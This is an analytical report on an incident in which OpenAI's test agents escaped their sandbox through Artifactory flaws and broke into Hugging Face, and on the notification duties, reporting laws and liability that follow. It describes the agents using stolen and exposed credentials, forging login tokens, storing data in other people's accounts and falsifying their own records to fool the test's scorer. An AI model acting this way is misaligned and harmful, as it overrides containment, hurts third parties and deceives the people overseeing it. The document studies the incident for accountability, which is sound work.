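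On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its agents had used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the attack on Hugging Face, and for a few more accounts during other tests. The agents relayed traffic and prepared attacks through one of the four accounts, stored data in another and only read from the other two. OpenAI did not name the services but promised to notify their owners.

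A service's owner is usually the easiest party to find and can disable a password within minutes. The account holder still needs a warning, because the same password may open other accounts and only the holder knows how important the files were. A lab that has only a user name can ask the service to pass on the warning.

The service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 shows why both matter. On 9 July, agents found one user's credentials for the service in an archive of a text-sharing website, and they used that account for storage until 13 July. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the account, so the company had little to repair. But the user's account held another company's secrets, and an investigator who traced the attack there could have mistaken the user for the attacker.

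The agents used Modal, a cloud computing service, as their base for the attack. One of Modal's customers was hosting an application for the CyberGym test that required no login, and on 9 July the agents took control of it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, writes that Modal's connection with the attack became public on 28 July. The next day, Hugging Face edited its account to clarify that the agents had not broken into Modal's infrastructure.

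Modal and its customer each needed a notice stating whether the agents had entered the whole platform, one account or one application, because the customer had to repair its application and Modal had to reassure its other users.

The agents also passed data through text-sharing sites, screenshot services and other public tools without breaking into them. The owners of these services don't need a breach notice, but the lab should ask them to remove any stolen data still there.

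### What they need first

The first message should list the credentials to revoke. OpenAI was right to ask Hugging Face on 20 July to replace the keys it had found, even though it had not yet established whose agents had stolen them. Lawyers have good reason to check a notice that may later become evidence, but a list of exposed credentials can go out before they finish because it contains no admissions.

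Changing passwords may not be enough to shut out an attacker. OpenAI's agents had also taken material that Hugging Face used to sign login tokens, and on 12 July they used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file. Someone who can forge tokens does not need a password, so the victim has to replace the signing keys as well. The agents had also enrolled an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network, and that kind of access can remain after passwords are changed.

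The victim also needs indicators, which are traces it can search for in its own records: the network addresses the model used, the accounts and files it created, and the exact hours of the activity, with the time zone. The notice should also list what the model read, copied or changed, and where the copies are. Changes are the most urgent because they may still be doing harm. If the lab is unsure about something, it should say so and send the notice anyway.

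The agents had credentials for Hugging Face's workplace messaging, so an intruder might have been able to read a warning the lab sent there. A phone call to the company's security staff would have been safer.

Under its plan for future incidents, OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. The plan will also settle who decides on notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for sending them.

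### When the lab does not know whom its model reached

The lab can start with the outside addresses in its network logs and the credentials in its agents' files. The lab can often tell from a credential which company issued it, even when it cannot tell who owns it. The issuer can revoke the credential and look up the owner. OpenAI traced a storage account to Hugging Face this way.

If some victims remain unidentified, the lab can give indicators of the attack, such as its server's address and the hours of the attack, to a national cybersecurity centre or publish them, so that organisations can search their own records. These two details would be of little use to someone trying to copy the attack. Waiting to identify every victim would leave the unidentified ones exposed.

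A lab should also compare public reports of break-ins with its own tests. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face only about its own data. If it had asked which network addresses the attacker used, it might have found the connection three days earlier, provided Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's server name and was willing to share it.

### The legal duties

The main reporting laws apply to AI developers, software manufacturers, listed companies, infrastructure operators and organisations that hold personal data. Each law has its own reporting trigger, and none was written for a lab whose model breaks into another company.

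| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom, and how fast | In force | July 2026 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | "Critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 | Unclear; a state official said no |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | Same definition | State office, 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Not triggered, not yet in force |
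| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | AI Office, without undue delay | 2 August 2025; enforceable a year later | Unclear; OpenAI reported |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, including OpenAI | Model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, 5 days | Voluntary, since August 2025 | Probably triggered |
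| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer, here JFrog | Actively exploited flaw, or severe incident affecting the product's security | National response team and the EU agency ENISA; 24 hours, then 72 | 11 September 2026 | Not triggered, not yet in force |
| US securities rules | Listed company | Material cybersecurity incident | Public filing, 4 business days after finding it material | December 2023 | Not triggered for OpenAI or Hugging Face; probably not for JFrog |
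| US critical infrastructure act (CIRCIA) | Operators that the final rule covers | Substantial cyber incident | CISA, 72 hours | When CISA's final rule takes effect | Unclear |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisation in charge of the data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority, 72 hours; the people affected, if the risk is high | May 2018 | Unclear for Hugging Face |
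| California's data-breach law | Business holding the data | Theft of listed kinds of personal information | Affected residents, 30 days; attorney general if over 500 people | 2003; 30-day limit since January 2026 | No public evidence that it was |

### Whether the EU AI Act required a report

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, about the Hugging Face attack, but may not have been required to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, identifies the meaning of "serious incident" and the status of unreleased models as two difficulties.

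Under the act, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of four results:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

On the wording alone, the attack probably falls outside this definition. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

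The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and so does its code of practice, which OpenAI signed. Neither is binding, but only the Commission enforces the duty. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were involved. If the code applied, it had five days to report, until 25 July.

The phrase "related to the model" could mean only attacks on the model, such as the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). LawAI points out that the guidelines also mention self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The attacker can therefore be the model itself. The code also lists hacking by a model among the risks that developers must address, so it would be odd if an actual attack by a model did not count.

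Unreleased models are a harder problem for regulators. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, reports that it is unclear how this provision applies when a model escapes from a closed test, as OpenAI's experimental model did.

LawAI answers that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, two days before the first breach of Hugging Face's systems, and a report about Sol's role could hardly leave out the experimental model, which was the main attacker. Sol's role was substantial, since agents using it ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines and copied private data. The argument still depends on Sol having been released before the breach. If only the experimental model had attacked, the case for a mandatory report would have been much weaker.

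OpenAI's report to the AI Office is weak evidence that the law required it, because the company has handled similar incidents differently. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI did report another incident from the spring, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when that report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

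The reporting rules in Article 73 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) leaves incidents involving general-purpose models to Article 55. A lab that checks only the better-known deadlines in Article 73 may therefore follow the wrong rule.

### Whether SB 53 covers a break-in that injures nobody

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt and nothing suggests the damage exceeded $1 billion.

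The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each part of this definition soon after OpenAI's announcement. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. ExploitGym was not designed to provoke deception, so the condition about tests was arguably met too. They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish, because the attack did limited damage and was far removed from mass injury.

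On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is the clearest official answer so far, but Snow gave it 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their review. LawAI has since noted that some agents falsified their own records, which makes deception much easier to argue than it was in July.

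California would have to show that the agents used deception to get round OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that this demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. A court could decide either way. The falsified records are the best evidence for the first point, but the agents escaped by exploiting Artifactory, and much of the known deception was aimed at the test's automated scorer. On the second point, the act's list of catastrophic scenarios includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, which describes the July attack fairly well apart from its scale.

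SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and LawAI found no public figure that shows whether the experimental model passed that threshold. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two may both be above or both be below the threshold.

If the duty did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report, 15 days after it connected its agents with the attack. The mandatory report would have needed only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use and a short description. OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July already contained more than that. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to comply.

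Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. LawAI sees a weakness in this requirement because a developer that assesses less has less to report.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words, so they have the same gap. California's Executive Order N-9-26 asks state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers events like the July attack. LawAI proposes making any autonomous cyberattack by a model reportable, even if it causes no harm, and extending the reporting duty to unreleased models of any size. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen its law, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

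LawAI's definition would be easier to apply because a developer can tell that its model has attacked someone without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. It would also produce more reports of minor incidents, such as a model guessing one weak password. The extra work would be manageable if developers sent a brief notice for every attack and a full report only for serious ones.

### Whether a lab's model can be a "malicious actor"

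Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its software to send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on the market, so they apply to existing versions of Artifactory.

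The act counts a flaw as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" used it in a system without the owner's permission. OpenAI's agents clearly lacked permission to take over Artifactory. It is harder to say whether they were a "malicious actor", because nobody at OpenAI wanted them to do it.

The act does not define a malicious actor, but its introduction says manufacturers need not report flaws that people find without malicious intent during good-faith testing. This suggests that intent matters, so a vendor could argue that a test involves no malicious actor if no human meant harm. But the exception is for testing that promotes the security of the system's owner and users, and OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, not looking for flaws in Artifactory. The agents' conduct therefore fits neither the idea of a criminal attacker nor the exception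 for researchers.

Judging the actor by its conduct fits the law's purpose better. National response teams need early warnings to protect other users, who are in the same danger whether a criminal or a test agent left a working exploit on the internet. The agents stole credentials, forged tokens and stored attack files in someone else's account. A vendor that found those traces without knowing who left them would assume malice, and it would have only 24 hours to decide.

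As with the seven-day disclosure limit, the opposite reading makes more sense when the exploit never leaves the lab. The act does not make this distinction, so the Commission or a court would have to make it. Until then, a vendor in doubt can report voluntarily under the act without deciding whether the actor was malicious.

Whether the 24-hour limit applies also depends on what the lab tells the vendor. If the duty had applied in July, JFrog could have had to send a warning by 7 July, after OpenAI's report of 6 July. But if OpenAI described the flaw without saying that its agents had used it, JFrog would have had no evidence of exploitation and no reason to send a warning.

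The later attacks on Artifactory are a simpler case because the attackers were outsiders. On 11 September, the day the duty took effect, CISA listed two Artifactory flaws as exploited. If JFrog first obtained reliable evidence of those attacks that day or later, it had 24 hours to warn the authorities. If it had that evidence earlier, whether it had to report them depends on whether the duty covers exploitation that a manufacturer discovered before that date.

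### Listed companies, infrastructure and personal data

US securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident if investors would consider it important. OpenAI and Hugging Face were not listed in July. JFrog is listed, but the rules concern a company's own information systems, and the agents attacked a copy of JFrog's product on OpenAI's machines. If a listed lab's agents had taken over its research systems, as OpenAI's did, the lab would have had to consider seriously whether the rules required disclosure. This is a practical issue for listed companies such as Meta, which disclosed a similar breakout soon after OpenAI, according to The Next Web.

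The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its requirement to report incidents within 72 hours begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA had planned to publish that rule in May 2026. Even then, a website for sharing AI models would have to report a break-in only if the website met the rule's definition of a covered operator and the break-in met its definition of a substantial incident.

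Data-breach law applies to the organisation that held the data, so any duty to give notice in July fell mainly on Hugging Face. EU law required a notice only if the five customer datasets, the search records or the internal systems that the agents entered contained information about identifiable people. Even then, Hugging Face did not have to notify the authority if the breach was unlikely to put those people at risk.

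The 72-hour limit starts when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. Hugging Face had detected the attack by 13 July, so a first notice would have been due by 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. EU law lets an organisation send details in stages, which helps a victim waiting for evidence from a lab. California's law covers a narrower range of information, such as identity numbers and passwords for online accounts. No public evidence shows that the agents took enough of this information from customers to trigger a notice.

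### Official inquiries

Reuters reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Forlini, but the date is not public and the FBI declined to comment.

US state attorneys general acted next. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes the letter's instruction to keep all records of the attack, "including the use of any other accounts or services". This covers Hugging Face as well as the account holders and services that OpenAI had not publicly named. The states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack.

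Alabama followed on 21 August with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the state is investigating possible violations of its consumer protection law, and that OpenAI promised to share its technical report with the relevant authorities. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

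California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents.

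Some of those messages may be notices to affected organisations. But the 80 incidents are not necessarily 80 break-ins, and without the details outsiders cannot tell how many organisations needed a warning. OpenAI replied that it had notified affected organisations and published detailed reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem common to every major lab (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not depend on the definition in SB 53.

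The EU inquiry became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' break-ins. The questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, so OpenAI faced a formal inquiry despite its early disclosure. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

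### What each authority would learn

Suppose the same attack happened in 2027, all the laws in the table except CIRCIA were in force, and each company reported everything its own duty might require.

| Who reports | To whom | What the report would cover | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | National response team and ENISA | The flaw, affected versions and the fix | What the agents did at Hugging Face |
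| OpenAI | AI Office, and possibly California and New York | The models, the test and the attack | Whose personal data Hugging Face held |
| Hugging Face | Data protection authority and police | The data and systems affected | How the agents escaped from OpenAI |
| Modal's customer and Organization 1's user | Possibly nobody | Nothing | The use of their application or account |

Every report could be accurate and on time without any authority seeing the whole attack. ENISA might treat the flaw as an ordinary software problem. The data protection authority might look for a criminal when an AI model had carried out the attack. A California official who read only the short statement SB 53 requires would not learn which other organisations needed help.

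The authorities may share some of the information they receive. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other AI developers with the same weakness. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside Europe that have agreed to protect it. Sharing under either law depends on an official realising that another agency holds a related report.

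The lab could make it easier to connect reports of the same incident by giving the incident a reference number and asking the vendor and victims to include it in their reports. A CVE number already links reports about a single flaw, but the July attack involved several flaws and at least one break-in that needed no flaw in Artifactory. With a shared incident number, ENISA could tell that JFrog's report and OpenAI's concerned the same event without waiting for either company to publish its account.

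## Who is responsible for the damage

To break into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents needed flaws in JFrog's software, weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems and credentials that users had left in public. Several parties therefore helped to cause the break-in. Whether a party could easily have prevented it is a separate question, and so is whether that party has to pay for the damage. For example, the users who published their credentials made the attack easier and could have avoided the mistake with almost no effort, but hardly anyone would make them pay to clean up Hugging Face's servers.

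### The case against each party

OpenAI both developed the models and operated its copy of Artifactory. Different companies can hold these two roles, as when Irregular ran a test on OpenAI's models, so it helps to judge the developer's decisions separately from the operator's.

OpenAI trained its experimental model to be persistent and to work with other agents, removed the filters that normally block hacking, and gave it hacking tasks. The research company Forrester criticises OpenAI for trusting the test environment to contain its models while pushing them to defeat obstacles. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and resumed testing on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory.

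OpenAI can reply that a lab has to remove the filters to learn what a model can do, and that it is better to learn this in a test than after release. It also had other barriers, which partly worked. On 9 July, its network controls blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox, and the agent reached the internet only through Artifactory. The need to measure what a model can do is a good reason to switch off filters that would spoil the test, but not to go without monitoring, which can alert a person without changing the model's score. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the attack as unsafe.

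As the operator, OpenAI gave the agents a shared Artifactory login and let Artifactory fetch software from the internet. Other customers use Artifactory in the same way, but few give access to hundreds of agents instructed to hack. OpenAI could have preloaded the necessary packages onto a copy with no outside connection, though researchers would then have had to wait whenever they needed something new. It accepted similar delays after the attack, when it removed Artifactory from the environment and, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted, introduced strict controls that slowed its research.

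JFrog supplied a product with serious flaws, and only JFrog could fix them for every customer. It can reply that all complex software has unknown flaws, that it supplied a package store, not a system for containing hostile agents, and that it could not fix flaws nobody had reported. This defence is weaker for the flaws that JFrog had fixed by late May without telling customers on older versions why they should upgrade. It is unclear which version OpenAI was running, and therefore whether an earlier warning would have helped.

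Hugging Face's dataset processing had at least two flaws, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The company invites strangers to upload files, so it had reason to expect malicious ones and to isolate the machines that open them. But the agents moved quickly from one of those machines into several clusters.

Hugging Face's best defence is that a weakness does not give anyone permission to exploit it. It also detected the attack before OpenAI did, despite facing hundreds of agents over a weekend. Its staff worked under restrictions that the attacking models did not have. When they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the logs contained real attack commands, so the staff had to switch to GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model.

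The credential owners broke a basic security rule, and one public dataset alone contained 14 of their credentials. In their defence, a user's credential normally opens only that user's account. The agents gained control of Hugging Face's internal systems mostly with the company's own keys, which they stole once inside. Modal's customer, whose application required no login, has a similar defence, since it had no reason to expect that a test application would help someone attack another company.

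### Would the break-in have happened anyway?

Lawyers often test whether something caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. In the table, one decision changes at a time.

| Party | What it could have done differently | Would the break-in still have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as lab | Kept the tests stopped after 5 July until it had studied the agents' messages and looked for more flaws | No, though a careless restart could have led to another one |
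| OpenAI as operator | Given the agents a copy of Artifactory without an outside connection | Probably not, unless the agents had found another way out |
| JFrog | Fixed the flaw that agents used on 8 July before anyone exploited it | Probably, because the agents found several others |
| Hugging Face | Fixed the two flaws in its dataset processing | Possibly, because the agents found other weaknesses, but they might have got less far |
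| Credential owners | Kept the 14 credentials out of the public dataset | Probably, because the agents could have looked for other credentials or opened an account |

The answers are most certain for OpenAI. The attack came from tests that ran after 7 July, so it would not have happened that weekend without those tests.

Under this test of causation, JFrog would escape blame for each flaw by pointing to the others, because Artifactory had so many that fixing one would probably have changed nothing. California courts have more room to avoid that odd result because they ask whether a party's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Fixing all the flaws the agents used would have made the break-in much less likely, but that is a lot to ask of any vendor.

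### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

Legal scholars call the party that could have avoided a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", a term associated with Guido Calabresi's work on accidents. American courts sometimes use a related rule to decide whether someone was careless. Judge Learned Hand stated it in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A party should take a precaution if

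B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a week's pause would have cost OpenAI $500,000 in delayed research, and restarting immediately carried a 5 percent risk of a $20 million break-in. The expected loss is $1 million, twice the cost of the pause, so OpenAI should have waited.

These numbers are invented, but under most plausible ones OpenAI had the easiest effective precaution, which was to pause one group of tests. JFrog would have had to find every exploitable flaw in a large product, and Hugging Face every exploitable flaw in a large website. OpenAI was also the only one of the three that knew, on 6 July, that agents trained in hacking had just taken over the software separating them from the internet. The credential owners could have removed their credentials even more easily, but that would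 probably not have stopped the attack.

OpenAI's strongest objection is that P looked much smaller before July, when no lab had publicly reported an accident like this one. But some evidence was already available in the paper that introduced ExploitGym on 11 May, which OpenAI researchers co-wrote. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points out that the paper had recorded agents going beyond the flaw they were assigned. Of the 210 times GPT-5.5 captured the secret that marks success, 90 did not count because it had got in through a different flaw.

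Taking an unapproved route into a test target is very different from attacking another company. The takeover of Artifactory is better evidence that OpenAI should have expected trouble, because Artifactory was a real system that the agents had no permission to enter. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects that the next lab will find it harder to claim that it was surprised.

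### Criminal law and intent

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. An OpenAI employee who did what the agents did would very probably have committed that crime. But there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from August 2026, says that no court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

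Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could use a part of the act that covers reckless damage. OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards on a model with strong hacking skills and left it a link to the outside, which a court might well consider reckless. But this offence applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". Recklessness doesn't meet that requirement, so prosecutors would need another way to show that OpenAI intended the access.

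Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld the conviction of its author, Robert Morris, even though he had not meant to cause the damage. But Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI tried, inadequately, to keep its agents off them. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system, but Porsche, like Morris, had sent out its software on purpose.

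Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness, meaning that someone strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's response to the June alert looks more like bad judgement, because its staff investigated before deciding that the run could continue. It would be different if a manager had suspected that agents were breaking into other companies and had told staff not to look.

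Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sorts possible cases by what the person in charge of the agent wanted. If that person orders a break-in, the agent is a tool, and the law applies as usual. If the instructions are vague, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable. Intent is hardest to prove when the agent does something nobody anticipated, although ignored warnings and disabled safeguards can make it easier. OpenAI's case falls between the last two. OpenAI ordered hacking, but against test targets, and it had disabled safeguards and failed to act on a warning.

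A prosecutor might also argue that the agents' intent counts as OpenAI's. A company can commit a crime through an employee because the law can treat the employee's intent as the company's. The agents left written reasoning about their plans, which would be powerful evidence if an employee had written it. But a model is not a legal person, and whether its reasoning can count as a company's intent is an open question.

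In June, before the attack, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases involving AI. The order did not change what prosecutors have to prove. On 31 July, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) reported no indication of a criminal investigation into OpenAI, and no charges have become public.

British law has a similar gap. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires someone to intend unauthorised access, so it probably would not cover a lab whose model escaped by accident. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether releasing a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness should be an offence. Such an offence would give labs a stronger reason to isolate their tests, but it would have to distinguish a badly run test from one that failed despite reasonable precautions.

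### Whether Hugging Face could recover its costs

Hugging Face could sue under the CFAA without waiting for a prosecutor. It could claim losses such as the cost of an investigation, but it would have to prove a violation and so would face the same problem of intent. The act also rules out civil claims for negligent design of software. This protects JFrog, and OpenAI might try to use it against a claim that it designed its model or test environment carelessly.

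California's computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission. Since 1 January 2026, another California law has prevented a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how a lawsuit against OpenAI combines the two laws.

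The new law clearly stops OpenAI from defending itself just by saying that the agents acted alone, but the person suing must still prove every part of the claim, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. It is uncertain whether these two rules fit together. OpenAI would argue that it is pointing out a missing part of the claim, which the new law allows. The other side would answer that this is the forbidden defence in different words, because OpenAI didn't know only because its AI was acting autonomously. The law also lets companies dispute whether the harm was foreseeable and blame someone else.

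A negligence claim would not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused it a loss. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most lawsuits of this kind to depend on negligence, and think further incidents would make it easier to prove that such break-ins are foreseeable.

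The main obstacle may be that American courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence when a stranger has lost only money. In 2019, the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage. Much of Hugging Face's loss was probably staff time and investigators' fees. It could argue that the agents damaged its property by taking control of its machines and altering a code repository, but a court might not agree.

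The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, with qualifications, as a way to deal with harm from advanced AI models while regulation remains weak. His argument is strongest for physical injuries, which are his main concern and are not affected by the rule about financial loss. Suing over an attack that shut down a hospital and injured patients would be much easier than suing over the one on Hugging Face.

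If Hugging Face won, a California jury could reduce the award by Hugging Face's share of the blame. For example, if the loss was $10 million and the jury found Hugging Face 20 percent responsible because of its weak internal barriers, the company would receive $8 million. If the jury also held JFrog partly responsible, Hugging Face could generally still collect the whole $8 million from OpenAI, which could then seek a contribution from JFrog.

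A contract claim might be simpler, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and someone who sues for breach does not normally have to prove intent or carelessness. The result would depend on whether the companies' agreement covered what OpenAI's agents did through other people's accounts, and on any limit it placed on damages.

### What JFrog might owe

To recover its own losses from JFrog, OpenAI would have to start with its software licence. Commercial licences commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about what the customer paid over the previous year, and exclude indirect losses. Courts usually enforce such terms between companies but may make exceptions for fraud or gross negligence. A customer that paid $100,000 that year and lost $5 million might recover no more than $100,000, even if it proved the vendor was at fault. OpenAI's terms with JFrog may differ.

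Vendors defend these caps by saying they cannot know how each customer will use a product. The same program might store packages for a small website or separate hundreds of hacking agents from the internet, and a vendor with unlimited liability would have to charge every customer enough to cover the most dangerous use. But the caps also give vendors less reason to prevent flaws. Lewis Silkin recommends strong contracts with vendors, which can help the customer but not a third party that the customer's model attacks.

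JFrog's licence with OpenAI does not bind Hugging Face. But Hugging Face would have to show that JFrog owed it a duty of care, and would face the same difficulty recovering purely financial loss. JFrog would also argue that OpenAI's decision to run the tests was the real cause. A court could reject that argument if it found that JFrog should have foreseen intruders using a flaw in one customer's Artifactory to attack someone else.

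In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for some victims to sue vendors. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a criminal exploits a flaw in home storage software and wipes a family's photographs, the family may be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer cannot use a licence term to exclude its liability, nor can it pay less because a criminal was also to blame.

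The directive would have done little for Hugging Face even if it had applied in July. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI's agents mostly copied data instead of destroying it. The experimental model may also fall outside the directive because OpenAI never put it on the market. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so negligence claims still depend on each member state's law.

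### Lawsuits and compensation

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the attack against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST seeks no damages, but wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter computer systems without authorisation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

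LASST was not a victim of the attack, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets others challenge illegal business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. If a judge does not accept that as a loss, they could dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI is responsible for its agents.

On 12 November, four other nonprofits used the same law to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack and treats it as one of many cases in which labs lost control of their models. Many such accidents would make it harder for any lab to call the next one unforeseeable. But most of the cases became public after the attack, so they do not prove that OpenAI should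 have foreseen it.

California's lawsuit of 16 November also does not require the state to prove that OpenAI intended a break-in. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it could harm anyone with a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI could answer that an attack on one company does not interfere with a right shared by the whole public. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions, and that claim could succeed even if the court rejected the nuisance argument.

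The state is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents in the complaint counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

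None of these lawsuits is likely to compensate Hugging Face. The nonprofits want court orders, and California's penalties would go to public funds. The state is also asking OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, but Hugging Face's main loss was the cost of responding to the attack, not money it had paid to OpenAI.

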